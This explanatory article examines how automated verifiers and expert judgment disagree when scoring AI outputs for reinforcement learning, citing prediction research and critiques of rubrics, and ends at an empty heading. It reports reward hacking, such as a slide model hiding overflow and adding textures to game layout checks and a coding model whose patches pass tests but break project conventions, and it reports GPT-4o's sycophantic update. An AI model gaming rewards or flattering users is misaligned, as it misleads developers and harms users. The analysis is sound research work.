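# When automated verifiers and expert judgment disagree about AI outputs

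## How automated verifiers and experts judge model outputs

Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, produces answers that are then scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer is often a verifier, a program or second model that works without a human reader. When the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether a final answer matches the answer key or code passes its tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). These checks cost little to run, and RLVR has become a standard way to improve reasoning in mathematics and programming. But experts who read the same outputs as a whole sometimes reach the opposite verdict, which gives the developer conflicting signals.

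*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from jsonschema, an open-source C++ project. The model has to route every warning in the program through a new function, LOG_WARNING, which adds the prefix "warning:" and prints to the error stream. Some warnings run over several lines. For these, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through LOG_WARNING and wrote the remaining lines straight to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the program's behavior would not catch the difference. However, the project's standard for accepting a change requires the whole message to go through LOG_WARNING. If someone later changed the function to write to a file, the first line of each long warning would go to the file and the rest would still go to the screen.

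Cognition, a company with its own coding agent, worked with maintainers (the people who decide which changes enter a project) to build a benchmark that uses a written criterion to refuse changes. Maintainers also often refuse changes after reading the code themselves. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, found that they would decline roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests (METR, 2026).

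### What each kind of verifier compares

An answer checker suits questions with one short answer. It extracts the final answer from the response, normalizes it (by stripping spaces, for instance) and compares it with a reference answer, ignoring the reasoning. Each of these steps can fail. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning and ran the rewrites through four widely used checkers. They accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, depending on the checker. For one checker, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, so it would accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a period.

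A test suite runs the code and compares what it does with what the author of the tests expected. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from open-source Python projects, uses two groups of tests for each task. The first group fails on the original code and passes once the bug is fixed. The second passes both before and after a correct repair, so it can catch a repair that breaks something else. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the task description. A solution that works but gives the function another name fails every test in that file because the import fails. As OpenAI notes elsewhere, developers write the tests in a pull request (a proposed change to a project) to validate that one change, and such tests can be too strict for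 other correct solutions.

Proof checkers offer the strongest guarantee, but over a narrow range. Lean, the best-known, confirms that each step of a formal proof follows and that the proof establishes a formal statement. It does not confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a problem that asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal. The Lean version contained only the inequality, so a model could prove it without finding the equality cases.

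When no program can check the result, developers use a rubric, a written list of criteria, and have a language model decide whether the response meets each one. The model has to compare the response with the wording of each criterion, which leaves room for misreading. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several such graders with the majority vote of three stronger models. On medical prompts, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, agreed with the majority on 82.9% of judgments. It gave credit that the majority withheld in 10.3% and withheld credit that the majority gave in 6.8%. A larger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, made these errors in 4.8% and 3.2% of judgments, respectively.

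### How a score changes the policy

Suppose a policy attempts a coding task five times and one attempt passes the tests. A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the rest of its group. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, give the central equation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s + \epsilon}$$

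Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward, $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The result, $A_i$, is the attempt's advantage. With rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the passing attempt has an advantage of 2 and each failing attempt has an advantage of −0.5. Training then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the text of the passing attempt more probable and the text of the failing attempts less probable.

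Only reward differences within the group affect training, so if all five attempts pass, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task, even if a maintainer would merge one of them and refuse the other four. In the jsonschema example, tests of behavior would give both ways of printing a long warning the same reward, so training would not favor the one the maintainers want. The algorithm also can't distinguish a deserved reward from an undeserved one, and Gupta and Joshi write that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

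Rubrics produce finer differences. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 weighted criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. In one version of their method, a grader judges every criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share that the response $\hat{y}$ to prompt $x$ meets:

$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

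The rubric has $k$ criteria; $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. For example, an invented rubric for a question from someone with sudden chest pain could use the weights that Gunjal and colleagues give to essential, important and optional items. The response should tell the person to seek emergency care (1.0), list the symptoms that make the situation more urgent (0.7) and avoid jargon (0.3). The weights add up to 2.0, so a response that meets only the first and last criteria earns (1.0 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.65.

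A response that lists the symptoms in plain words but never mentions emergency care earns (0.7 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.5. A physician might well call that advice dangerous, but it gets half marks because the formula lets points on minor criteria make up for a failure on a major one. Designers can change the rule. Lu and colleagues mark some criteria as blockers, and a patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Mahmoud and colleagues use a formula that also allows negative weights for faults and gives credit when the response avoids them.

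RLVR is the simplest case of the same formula. It has one criterion with a weight of 1, such as "the final answer matches the key," so the reward is either 0 or 1.

### Analytic and holistic scoring, reliability and validity

Grading by such a formula is called analytic scoring. The grader judges each criterion separately, and a fixed rule combines the results. A holistic judgment is one overall verdict on a piece of work, with no fixed rule for combining its qualities. People can score analytically, as when a physician fills in a checklist, and models can judge holistically. Gunjal and colleagues also trained policies on the scores of a model that read the whole rubric and then gave a single rating from 1 to 10. For comparison, they used a rubric-free judge, a model that gave the same kind of rating without seeing any rubric.

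Reliability is how consistent a score is across raters, occasions and tasks. Validity is how well the score reflects the quality it is meant to measure. Programs are usually reliable because they give the same verdict on the same input every time, but they also repeat their mistakes. One of the checkers in the audit by Xin treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%, so if the correct answer is 10,000 and the policy writes 10,001, the checker accepts it every time. Of the off-by-one answers on which it returned a verdict, it accepted all those where the correct answer was 10,000 or more and none where it was smaller. Its scores are perfectly reliable but invalid for large whole numbers. Running the check again and averaging the results helps against random error but would not correct this one.

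The worry with experts is more often that they reject acceptable work. METR resubmitted 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without telling the maintainers where the patches came from, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Some of that shortfall may come from the artificial setting, since the maintainers reviewed old versions of the code without their usual automatic checks. Still, a maintainer's rejection is clearly weaker evidence against a patch than it seems without this baseline.

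### Measuring agreement

Suppose a verifier and an expert each accept or reject the same 100 outputs, with these invented results:

| | Expert accepts | Expert rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verifier accepts** | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| **Verifier rejects** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 15 = 60 outputs, or 60%, which sounds respectable. But the verifier accepts 80% of everything and the expert 50%, and two raters who accepted at those rates with no regard to the outputs would both accept 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of them and both reject 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. Chance alone would therefore produce 50% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieve:

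$$\kappa = \frac{0.60 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.2$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, so this verifier and this expert agree only a little more often than chance.

If the expert's verdict is the standard, the 35 outputs that only the verifier accepts are false positives (it accepts what it should reject), and the 5 that only the expert accepts are false negatives (it rejects what it should accept). Papers turn these counts into rates in two ways, which can give very different numbers. The GPT-4o-mini error rates above are shares of all judgments, which here would give 35% and 5%. Gupta and Joshi instead divide the false positives by the number of outputs the verifier should reject, and the false negatives by the number it should accept, which here gives 35 / 50 = 70% and 5 / 50 = 10%.

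The second pair of rates is more informative about training. An output that the expert would accept has a 90% chance of a reward, and one that the expert would reject has a 70% chance, so the policy has a difference of only 0.2 to learn from, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier. Gupta and Joshi derive this factor as 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. (It equals kappa in this table because the expert accepts exactly half the outputs.) If the errors are random, the weak signal mostly slows learning. But if the 35 false positives share a feature that the policy can learn to produce, such as a confident opening phrase, the policy can raise its reward, which is only a proxy for quality, by producing that feature more often, even if quality stays the same or falls. Researchers call this reward hacking.

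All of this assumes that the expert's verdict is correct, which depends on what the developer wants. The reward for the jsonschema patch was correct if the aim is a program that prints the right warnings, but it was a false positive if the aim is code that other people can safely modify for years. Gupta and Joshi make a similar point about mathematics, where a correct answer that rests on flawed steps is a false positive only if the reward should reflect valid reasoning.

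A table like this one leaves open why the verdicts differ and which should govern training. The verifier may misapply its criteria, the criteria may omit something important, or the expert may be inconsistent or judging a different quality. One view favors checkable criteria, because other people can inspect them and repeat the scoring, while an overall impression can hide bias and whim. A second favors expert judgment, because no list captures everything that makes a piece of work good, and a policy trained on the list will learn to exploit what it omits. A third uses both in the reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, leans toward this kind of combination when it treats rubric scores as a complement to verifiable rewards.

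## The case for letting checkable criteria govern training

When a patch passes its tests but a maintainer rejects it, advocates of checkable criteria would let the tests set the reward. If the maintainer has a good reason, the model's developer can write it down as another criterion and apply it to every patch. If nobody can state the reason, the rejection may reflect only the maintainer's taste, which the model shouldn't be trained to copy.

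Time and money are part of the argument, because training needs a verdict on every attempt. In *AeSlides*, Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to lay out presentation slides, and one training run produced about 46,000 slides. For a separate test set, six annotators spent about 300 hours marking 21 kinds of flaw on 2,068 slides, or nearly nine minutes per slide. At that pace, they would have needed about 6,600 hours to mark the training slides. A program measured each slide's layout in about four seconds, most of it spent drawing the slide, at almost no cost.

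A program is also more consistent than METR's maintainers, who turned down some patches that their own projects had already merged. People can also argue with a written rule. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes recalls proposing a point system to a University of Oregon committee that had to cut fellowships. A colleague objected that nobody can systematize human judgment. Six months later the committee adopted such a system because it realized it could not defend cuts made by intuition.

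Fixed criteria also limit the influence of charm, because a formula that leaves out demeanor can't give it any weight. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), suspect that people who assess job candidates give too much weight to a demeanor that has nothing to do with later performance.

The case for checkable criteria also depends on their verdicts being no worse than the experts'. The main evidence that they can be this good comes from psychology, where researchers have compared experts with formulas for about a century.

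### Clinical and statistical prediction

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways to make a forecast from facts about a person. In the clinical method an expert makes the forecast by judgment, while in the statistical method a formula or table produces it. Later authors often call the second method mechanical, since the formula need not come from statistics.

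Meehl found about 20 studies that compared expert judgment with mechanical prediction. The sociologist Ernest Burgess published the earliest in 1928, and Grove and Meehl (1996) describe it in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. For each of 3,000 parolees in Illinois, Burgess counted how many of 21 facts, such as age and number of previous offenses, were favorable. Three prison psychiatrists who made their own forecasts were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. In another study, counselors predicted the grades of college freshmen after interviewing them and reading their test scores and personal records. An equation that used only high school record and an aptitude test did as well as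 the counselors for the women and better for the men.

After a later correction to one study, the formula had done at least as well as the experts in all of Meehl's comparisons. Later research has mostly agreed. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled studies of human health and behavior and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl break down the same project's 136 studies. They counted one method as better only if the difference was at least about as large as 60% correct against 50%. The formula was better in 64 studies, the experts were better in 8, and the two were roughly even in the other 64. The experts usually had more information than the formula and never had less. Their experience made little difference, and the eight studies in which they did better had no obvious feature in common.

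Kuncel and colleagues examined 25 samples from 17 studies, all on jobs or education. They report correlations between predictions and later outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For job performance, the correlation was 0.44 for mechanical combination and 0.28 for holistic judgment. The gap was also wide for performance in job training (0.31 against 0.16) and for grades (0.58 against 0.48). It was narrower for promotion (0.42 against 0.36) and almost absent for other academic results, such as completing a degree (0.47 against 0.46). Some formulas had an unfair advantage because researchers had tuned their weights on the same people whose results the formulas then predicted. Under the strictest correction for this, the advantage of mechanical combination disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though it did not reverse.

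Even the better method, with a correlation of 0.44, accounts for only about 19% of the variation in job performance. Dawes describes a similar comparison, in which a formula had a correlation of 0.4 and an admissions committee 0.2. A dean dismissed it by saying, "Twice nothing is nothing." The reply was that accounting for 16% of the variation is better than accounting for 4%, and that nobody had shown the rest to be predictable.

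### Collecting information and combining it

In a study of Hodgkin's disease that Dawes takes from the psychologist Hillel Einhorn, doctors identified the right features of biopsies but combined them badly. They examined biopsies from 193 patients, all of whom later died, coding specific features of each biopsy and then rating the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the doctors' coded features did predict survival.

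In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested whether a formula could improve on experts using only their own judgments. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists read 11 questionnaire scores for each of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced their ratings. This "model of the judge" used no information about the true diagnoses, yet its predictions correlated with them at 0.31 on average, compared with 0.28 for the psychologists' ratings. Models built from a psychologist's ratings of some of the patients also tended to beat that psychologist on the rest.

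Goldberg's equations explain how a copy can outperform the original:

$$r_{\text{model}} = G R_e$$

$$r_{\text{judge}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

$R_e$ is how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis, $G$ is how closely the judge's model agrees with that sum, and $R_s$ is how closely the judge's ratings follow the model. $C$ measures whether the judge's departures from the model contain real insight, such as recognizing a telling combination of scores. For the typical psychologist, $G$ was 0.68, $R_e$ 0.46, $R_s$ 0.77 and $C$ 0.08. The model therefore scores 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. Multiplying by 0.77 cuts this to 0.24, and the insight term adds about 0.05, for a total of 0.29, which matches the measured 0.28 apart from rounding. So the psychologists did have some insight that the model lacked, but their inconsistency lowered their accuracy more than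 that insight raised it.

Averaging several experts' ratings also reduces inconsistency. The average of all 29 ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35. A model of that average reached only 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the noise and the model lost some of the experts' insight. A developer who can afford a panel therefore has less to gain from modeling its judgments. A formula that Goldberg had earlier built from actual diagnoses did better than both, at 0.44.

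It would be natural to conclude that the models worked because they captured each expert's sense of what matters most. Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, checked this by replacing the experts' weights with random ones. They kept only the direction of each cue, so that a higher test score, for instance, always counted in an applicant's favor. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. Dawes calls such formulas improper, since nobody has chosen the weights to fit the outcome. These are the correlations with the true outcome in five studies:

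| What was predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, by judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, by judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

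Equal weights beat both the judges and their models every time, because different weights often give similar totals. If $X$ and $Y$ are two unrelated cues measured on the same scale, $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ have a correlation of 0.8. Choosing the right cues and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the total matter much more than the weights, and Dawes credits people with being good at both.

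For AI training, this research supports having experts choose the criteria, and perhaps judge whether an answer meets each one, while a fixed rule turns the results into a reward. It gives less support to rubrics like those of Gunjal and colleagues, whose criteria came from language models. The rule doesn't have to be simple addition. Kuncel and colleagues count decision trees as mechanical, so a rule that gives zero to any medical answer that omits emergency care would also qualify.

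### Move 37 and slide layout

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where players conventionally avoided playing so early. The move surprised the professional commentators, and one at first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and many professionals came to admire the move.

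AlphaGo first learned to imitate human games, then improved by playing against itself, with a reward that depended only on who won. According to DeepMind, the part of AlphaGo that predicted human moves estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play move 37. A reward based on experts' first impressions would probably have discouraged the move. The win is limited evidence that the move was good, since the game lasted 211 moves and AlphaGo might have won without it. But winning is the whole aim in Go, so checking who won measures the intended quality directly. Few tasks that developers grade with rubrics have a check like that.

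Slide design is closer to those tasks. Pan and colleagues trained a model that writes slides as web pages, rewarding it on four things a program could measure: whether the slide had the standard 16:9 shape, how much of it was empty, whether elements overlapped or ran off the page, and whether the content leaned to one side. For comparison, they trained the same starting model on overall ratings from GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model that looked at a picture of each slide. They told GPT-5-mini about the same four flaws but had it give a single score.

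People with experience in slide design then scored the results without knowing which model had made them. The original model averaged 3.31, training on the overall rating raised this to 3.35, and training on the four rules raised it to 3.44. Also normalizing the reward from each rule separately brought the average to 3.56. The share of slides with roughly the right shape rose from 36% to 85%.

The overall rating worked poorly as a training reward partly because it often failed to distinguish between slides. In about 30% of the groups of eight slides that the policy made for one prompt, GPT-5-mini gave every slide the same score, so the policy learned nothing from those groups. With the full version of the rule-based reward, all eight scores were the same in 0.14% of groups. Models also missed flaws that a program can easily measure. GPT-5.2, a larger OpenAI model, rated nearly all slides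 as having the right shape, including some that were almost square.

This result supports checkable rules over a model's general impression. It doesn't show that rules beat expert judgment, because experts decided which method had won. Experts had also helped choose the rules. Annotators had marked flaws in pairs of slides and said which slide they preferred, and Pan and colleagues calculated which flaws best explained the preferences. Layout flaws carried the most weight. The procedure resembles Goldberg's, in that people supplied the judgments and a formula showed which features mattered to them.

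### When there is no independent outcome

Burgess could find out who had violated parole, and Einhorn knew how long each patient had lived. Many tasks given to language models have no such outcome. If the quality of an essay is just what good readers think of it, a formula can at most predict their opinion, so it can't be more accurate than those readers taken together.

Experts' later, better-informed judgments are still a useful standard, and several of the prediction studies used them. Kuncel and colleagues include supervisors' ratings among their measures of job performance. In Dawes's Oregon example, professors rated graduate students they had taught, in some cases for years. An equally weighted sum of test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated with those ratings at 0.48, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgments. The committee's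 figure rests on only 23 of the 111 students. So a formula can predict experts' considered opinion better than other experts can from a file. A developer could use a similar standard, for example by asking maintainers about a patch after they have worked with it for a year, and then test whether the criteria or the first reviews better predicted their answers.

Goldberg proposed modeling the judge for cases where nobody can measure the outcome, assuming that what worked for psychiatric diagnosis would work there too. Dawes gives an example in which the parties could not even agree on the aim. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and civil liberties groups opposed it. Two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, asked the policymakers which effects mattered and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those effects. The policymakers disagreed about how much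 weight each effect should get, so the researchers weighted them equally. This led to a bullet that was more likely to stop an attacker than the one in use and less likely to cause serious injury, and the city council and the other parties accepted it.

In Denver, however, the chosen bullet was better than the old one on both criteria, so no weighting could have favored the old one, and everyone had agreed on what to measure. If a list of criteria omits something important and no later outcome reveals the gap, applying the list consistently won't reveal it either. In that case, the prediction research supports combining the listed criteria by rule, but it doesn't show that the list is complete.

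### When a learner optimizes the criteria

A policy can learn to produce the features that the criteria reward without doing better work, whereas Burgess's parolees could not change their age or past offenses to suit the formula.

This also undermines the finding that weights hardly matter, which Dawes notes holds as long as the cues are not negatively correlated. If $X$ and $Y$ have equal variance and a correlation of −0.8, then $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ have a correlation of 0, so the choice of weights matters a great deal. Training can create such conflicts when the policy improves one feature at the expense of another. When Pan and colleagues left out the step that rescales their four measurements, the policy still learned to make slides of the right shape, but the slides' elements collided slightly more than before training. In their simulations of ordinary GRPO, one rule dominated the advantage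 when its rewards varied about three times as much as the others'.

Defenders of checkable criteria can reply that a policy will exploit any reward, including an overall rating, and that exploitation of a written rule is easier to find and fix. The slide experiment gives some support for this. The policy learned to hide overflowing content to make a slide seem the right shape, and to add textured backgrounds so that empty areas would not count as empty. Pan and colleagues found both tricks and changed the program to block them. With the overall rating, they could see that something was wrong but had no rule to correct. They could see the problem because GPT-5-mini slightly preferred the policy trained on its own ratings (4.75 against 4.73) to the policy trained on the four rules without the extra normalization, while people preferred the latter.

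Someone still has to notice a problem before it can be repaired. Pan and colleagues normally penalized the policy for moving too far from the original model. When they removed the penalty, the total reward rose from 3.35 to 3.89 and all four measurements improved, but the policy abandoned most of its designs and kept producing a few safe templates. None of the four measurements covered diversity. The researchers tried an existing diversity measure but decided not to use it because it tended to favor slides that ignored the user's instructions.

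## The case for letting expert judgment govern training

Advocates of expert judgment expect any list of criteria for open-ended work to have gaps, like the missing measure of diversity in the slide experiment, so they would let an expert's overall verdict decide which outputs are good. The fullest version of their argument comes from higher education, where overall marks were the norm in many fields until the mid-1990s and rubrics have steadily replaced them since. Sadler (2009) argues in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* that grading complex student work with rubrics often produces the wrong grade, and that the method itself is at fault.

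The argument covers essays, designs, clinical consultations and other work with no single correct answer. Sadler excludes tasks whose criteria capture everything that matters, such as devising a solution method that has to work, run efficiently and handle difficult cases. By that standard, tests could fully govern training on a programming puzzle but not on the jsonschema patch, because its maintainers also care how easily people can change the code later.

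### Sadler's argument against preset criteria

Rubrics for essays commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler cites a collection of more than 50 from published lists, and even that was incomplete. Some essays will therefore have an important strength or fault that the rubric omits. Sadler proposes a strict test under which a list is sufficient only if nobody can find or create an outstanding work that does not excel on every criterion, or a work that is strong on every criterion but not good. The second condition is especially hard to meet in AI training, where reward hacking can produce such works.

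Criteria also overlap and interact. Teachers who score an essay one criterion at a time often find that the first few already cover nearly everything they noticed. Confident prose, for instance, improves a sound argument but makes a wrong one more misleading. Six criteria can form 15 pairs and 42 larger combinations, and a weighted sum ignores all of these interactions. It also lets polish make up for barely addressing the question, though blockers like those in FrontierCode would prevent this. But Sadler suspects that experts use different rules at different grade levels without realizing it, so even an elaborate formula would probably miss some of what they do.

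Some criteria become relevant only after the grader has seen the work. A teacher may know exactly what makes an essay exceptional but be unable to give credit for it, because the rubric doesn't mention it and the teacher promised students to use only the published criteria. A developer training a model can add criteria at any time, but the outputs keep changing as training continues. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes the same problem among people grading the outputs of language models. They revised their criteria as they graded, which the paper calls criteria drift, and any change to the model could make them revise the criteria again. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that domain experts' criteria also shifted. Some themes came up less often after the experts had seen outputs, possibly because concrete examples narrowed their attention, so seeing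 the work may also make experts overlook things.

Finally, a work can satisfy each criterion and fail as a whole. Sadler describes student work that is polished, technically sophisticated and complete but doesn't come together. A teacher can also consider an essay brilliant but be unable to rate it outstanding on every criterion, so its total falls short of the top mark. (Similarly, experienced clinicians can score worse than trainees on checklists.) Teachers who notice a conflict between the total and their overall impression often trust the impression and quietly adjust the separate scores until the total matches.

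Sadler uses the term "indeterminacy" for the problem that a fixed list of criteria and a rule for combining scores can't produce the right grade for every work, even if the marker makes no mistakes. Adding criteria doesn't solve this, because the marker still has to combine the separate judgments into one grade. Sadler also doubts that the research in which formulas beat experts applies to grading, where no independent outcome shows who was right. He objects that teachers choose rubric weights without evidence, but this matters less if Dawes is right that weights make little difference.

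The evidence for these claims is thin. Sadler drew on conversations with academics and did not count how often each problem occurred. *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics* (Panadero and Jonsson, 2020) examined 27 publications and found that, with few exceptions, the evidence behind the criticisms was neither direct nor strong. Several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience. According to *Revitalising rubrics*, a Chartered College article for teachers, the remaining criticisms largely disappear when teachers use rubrics for feedback instead of final grades. This doesn't help developers much, because a reward works much more like a final grade.

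### Tacit knowledge

Adding each missing criterion to the rubric as experts discover it would answer Sadler only if experts can put what they know into words. Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts from the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist can balance with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how they do it. Medical students can learn symptoms from a textbook, but they need bedside practice to recognize a disease. Polanyi calls such knowledge tacit. If a maintainer's sense of good code is partly tacit, even a long and honest interview would leave some of it out of the rubric.

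People can sometimes make tacit knowledge explicit, though. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests did, but who couldn't at first explain how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified the cues they were using. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training program. A checklist written before the interviews would have missed some of the best evidence, which supports collecting experts' verdicts before anyone can explain them. But written criteria can sometimes catch up, since a checklist written after the interviews could have included that evidence.

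### When expert intuition deserves trust

Sadler accepts that the weaknesses of rubrics don't by themselves justify overall marks, which have well-documented faults of their own. A mediocre essay may get a different mark after a run of excellent ones, and markers may favor students they like or become more lenient as they tire. Sadler expects judgments of separate criteria to have some of the same faults. An advocate of expert judgment therefore needs a way to tell which experts to trust on which questions.

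Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuition, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions served them well, but they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the cues an expert can observe have a stable relation to what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgment is accurate. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman felt sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers, and he stayed sure after results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

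Kahneman and Klein also draw a narrower lesson from Meehl's research, that formulas beat experts mainly in two kinds of setting. Where cues are weak, a formula uses them consistently, and in highly predictable settings, a formula avoids people's lapses of attention. A good formula needs an adequate list of variables, a measurable outcome and fairly stable conditions. A rubric for open-ended writing will often lack the first two, and training changes the conditions by changing what the policy writes.

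Software maintainers meet the two conditions for some of their judgments. They see many changes to the same code, and failed builds and bug reports quickly expose certain mistakes. But feedback on whether a design is easy to modify may take years, and maintainers rarely learn how a patch they refused would have turned out. Their prediction that a patch will break something therefore deserves more trust than their prediction that it will make the code hard to modify. Maintainers also judge whether patches follow conventions they set themselves, which requires no prediction. The maintainers of jsonschema, for example, decide how their project prints warnings, so they can't be wrong about whether a patch follows that convention.

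Kahneman and Klein consider medicine a fairly regular environment, but note that physicians show expertise in some tasks and not in others. A physician who suspects an infection may have a test result within a day, while one who predicts how a patient will cope with a long illness gets slower and more ambiguous feedback. A physician judging a chatbot's answer has even less feedback to learn from, because they usually never find out what the user did next. They may reliably judge whether the symptoms call for emergency care, but be much less reliable at judging whether a particular wording will persuade a frightened stranger to seek it.

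A literary editor who predicts a book's success has the weakest claim. Sales depend partly on publicity and luck, and the editor rarely learns how a rejected manuscript would have sold. The feedback can even be misleading, because an editor who loves a book may win it a larger marketing budget and then take its sales as proof of good judgment. Kahneman and Klein cite an extreme case, an early 20th-century physician whose predictions of which patients would develop typhoid came true because he infected them when he felt their tongues with unwashed hands. When the editor judges whether a story is well written, however, the editor's authority rests mostly on whether other careful readers come to agree.

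All three experts also learned their cues from human work. Tidy comments in a patch may suggest that a human programmer understood the code, but a model can learn to write them without getting the code right. Experts would probably need to practice on model outputs and get feedback before their intuitions about those outputs deserved the same trust.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Before OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, it had to choose between its measurements and the judgment of some of its testers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its offline evaluations, which it runs before users see a model, generally looked good, and users in a small live trial seemed to like the new version. But some of the in-house experts who talk to each model before launch said its behavior "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about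 its tone and style, and the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or the users' own interests.

OpenAI relied on the positive results and released the update on April 24 and 25. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. It later called the launch the wrong decision and wrote that the testers had been noticing a problem its other evaluations missed.

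OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, but did not say what that signal measured.

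This episode only partly pitted a verifier against experts, because a thumbs-up is itself an overall human verdict. OpenAI acknowledged that such votes can favor agreeable answers, so the episode is stronger evidence against rewarding popularity than against checkable criteria. The missing criterion was already explicit in OpenAI's Model Spec, its written guide to how its models should behave, which discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no launch evaluation that tracked it. The testers' unease was still useful because it pointed to a problem before anyone had named it, though OpenAI gave no figures on how often such unease turns out to be a false alarm. In response, OpenAI both promised to let qualitative concerns block a launch even when the metrics look good and began adding evaluations for sycophancy.

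### From expert verdicts to a training reward

Experts can advise on a launch, but they can't grade every attempt in training. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) proposes having experts grade a fixed number of outputs once. The developer turns their judgments into a weighted rubric for a language model to apply, then checks that the rubric ranks outputs as the experts did before using it as a reward. The experts still govern training in the sense that the rubric is acceptable only if it matches their ranking.

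The pilot did not test the most important step, drawing criteria from experts, because it used general-purpose criteria. Its reward did move with the scores of a separate panel of judges, which is some evidence that the policy was not merely exploiting the rubric. But the finished rubric is still a fixed list, with the weaknesses Sadler describes. *Who Validates the Validators?* suggests that people may need to grade again whenever the outputs change, which could happen repeatedly during training.

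### Stated and implied weights in exam marking

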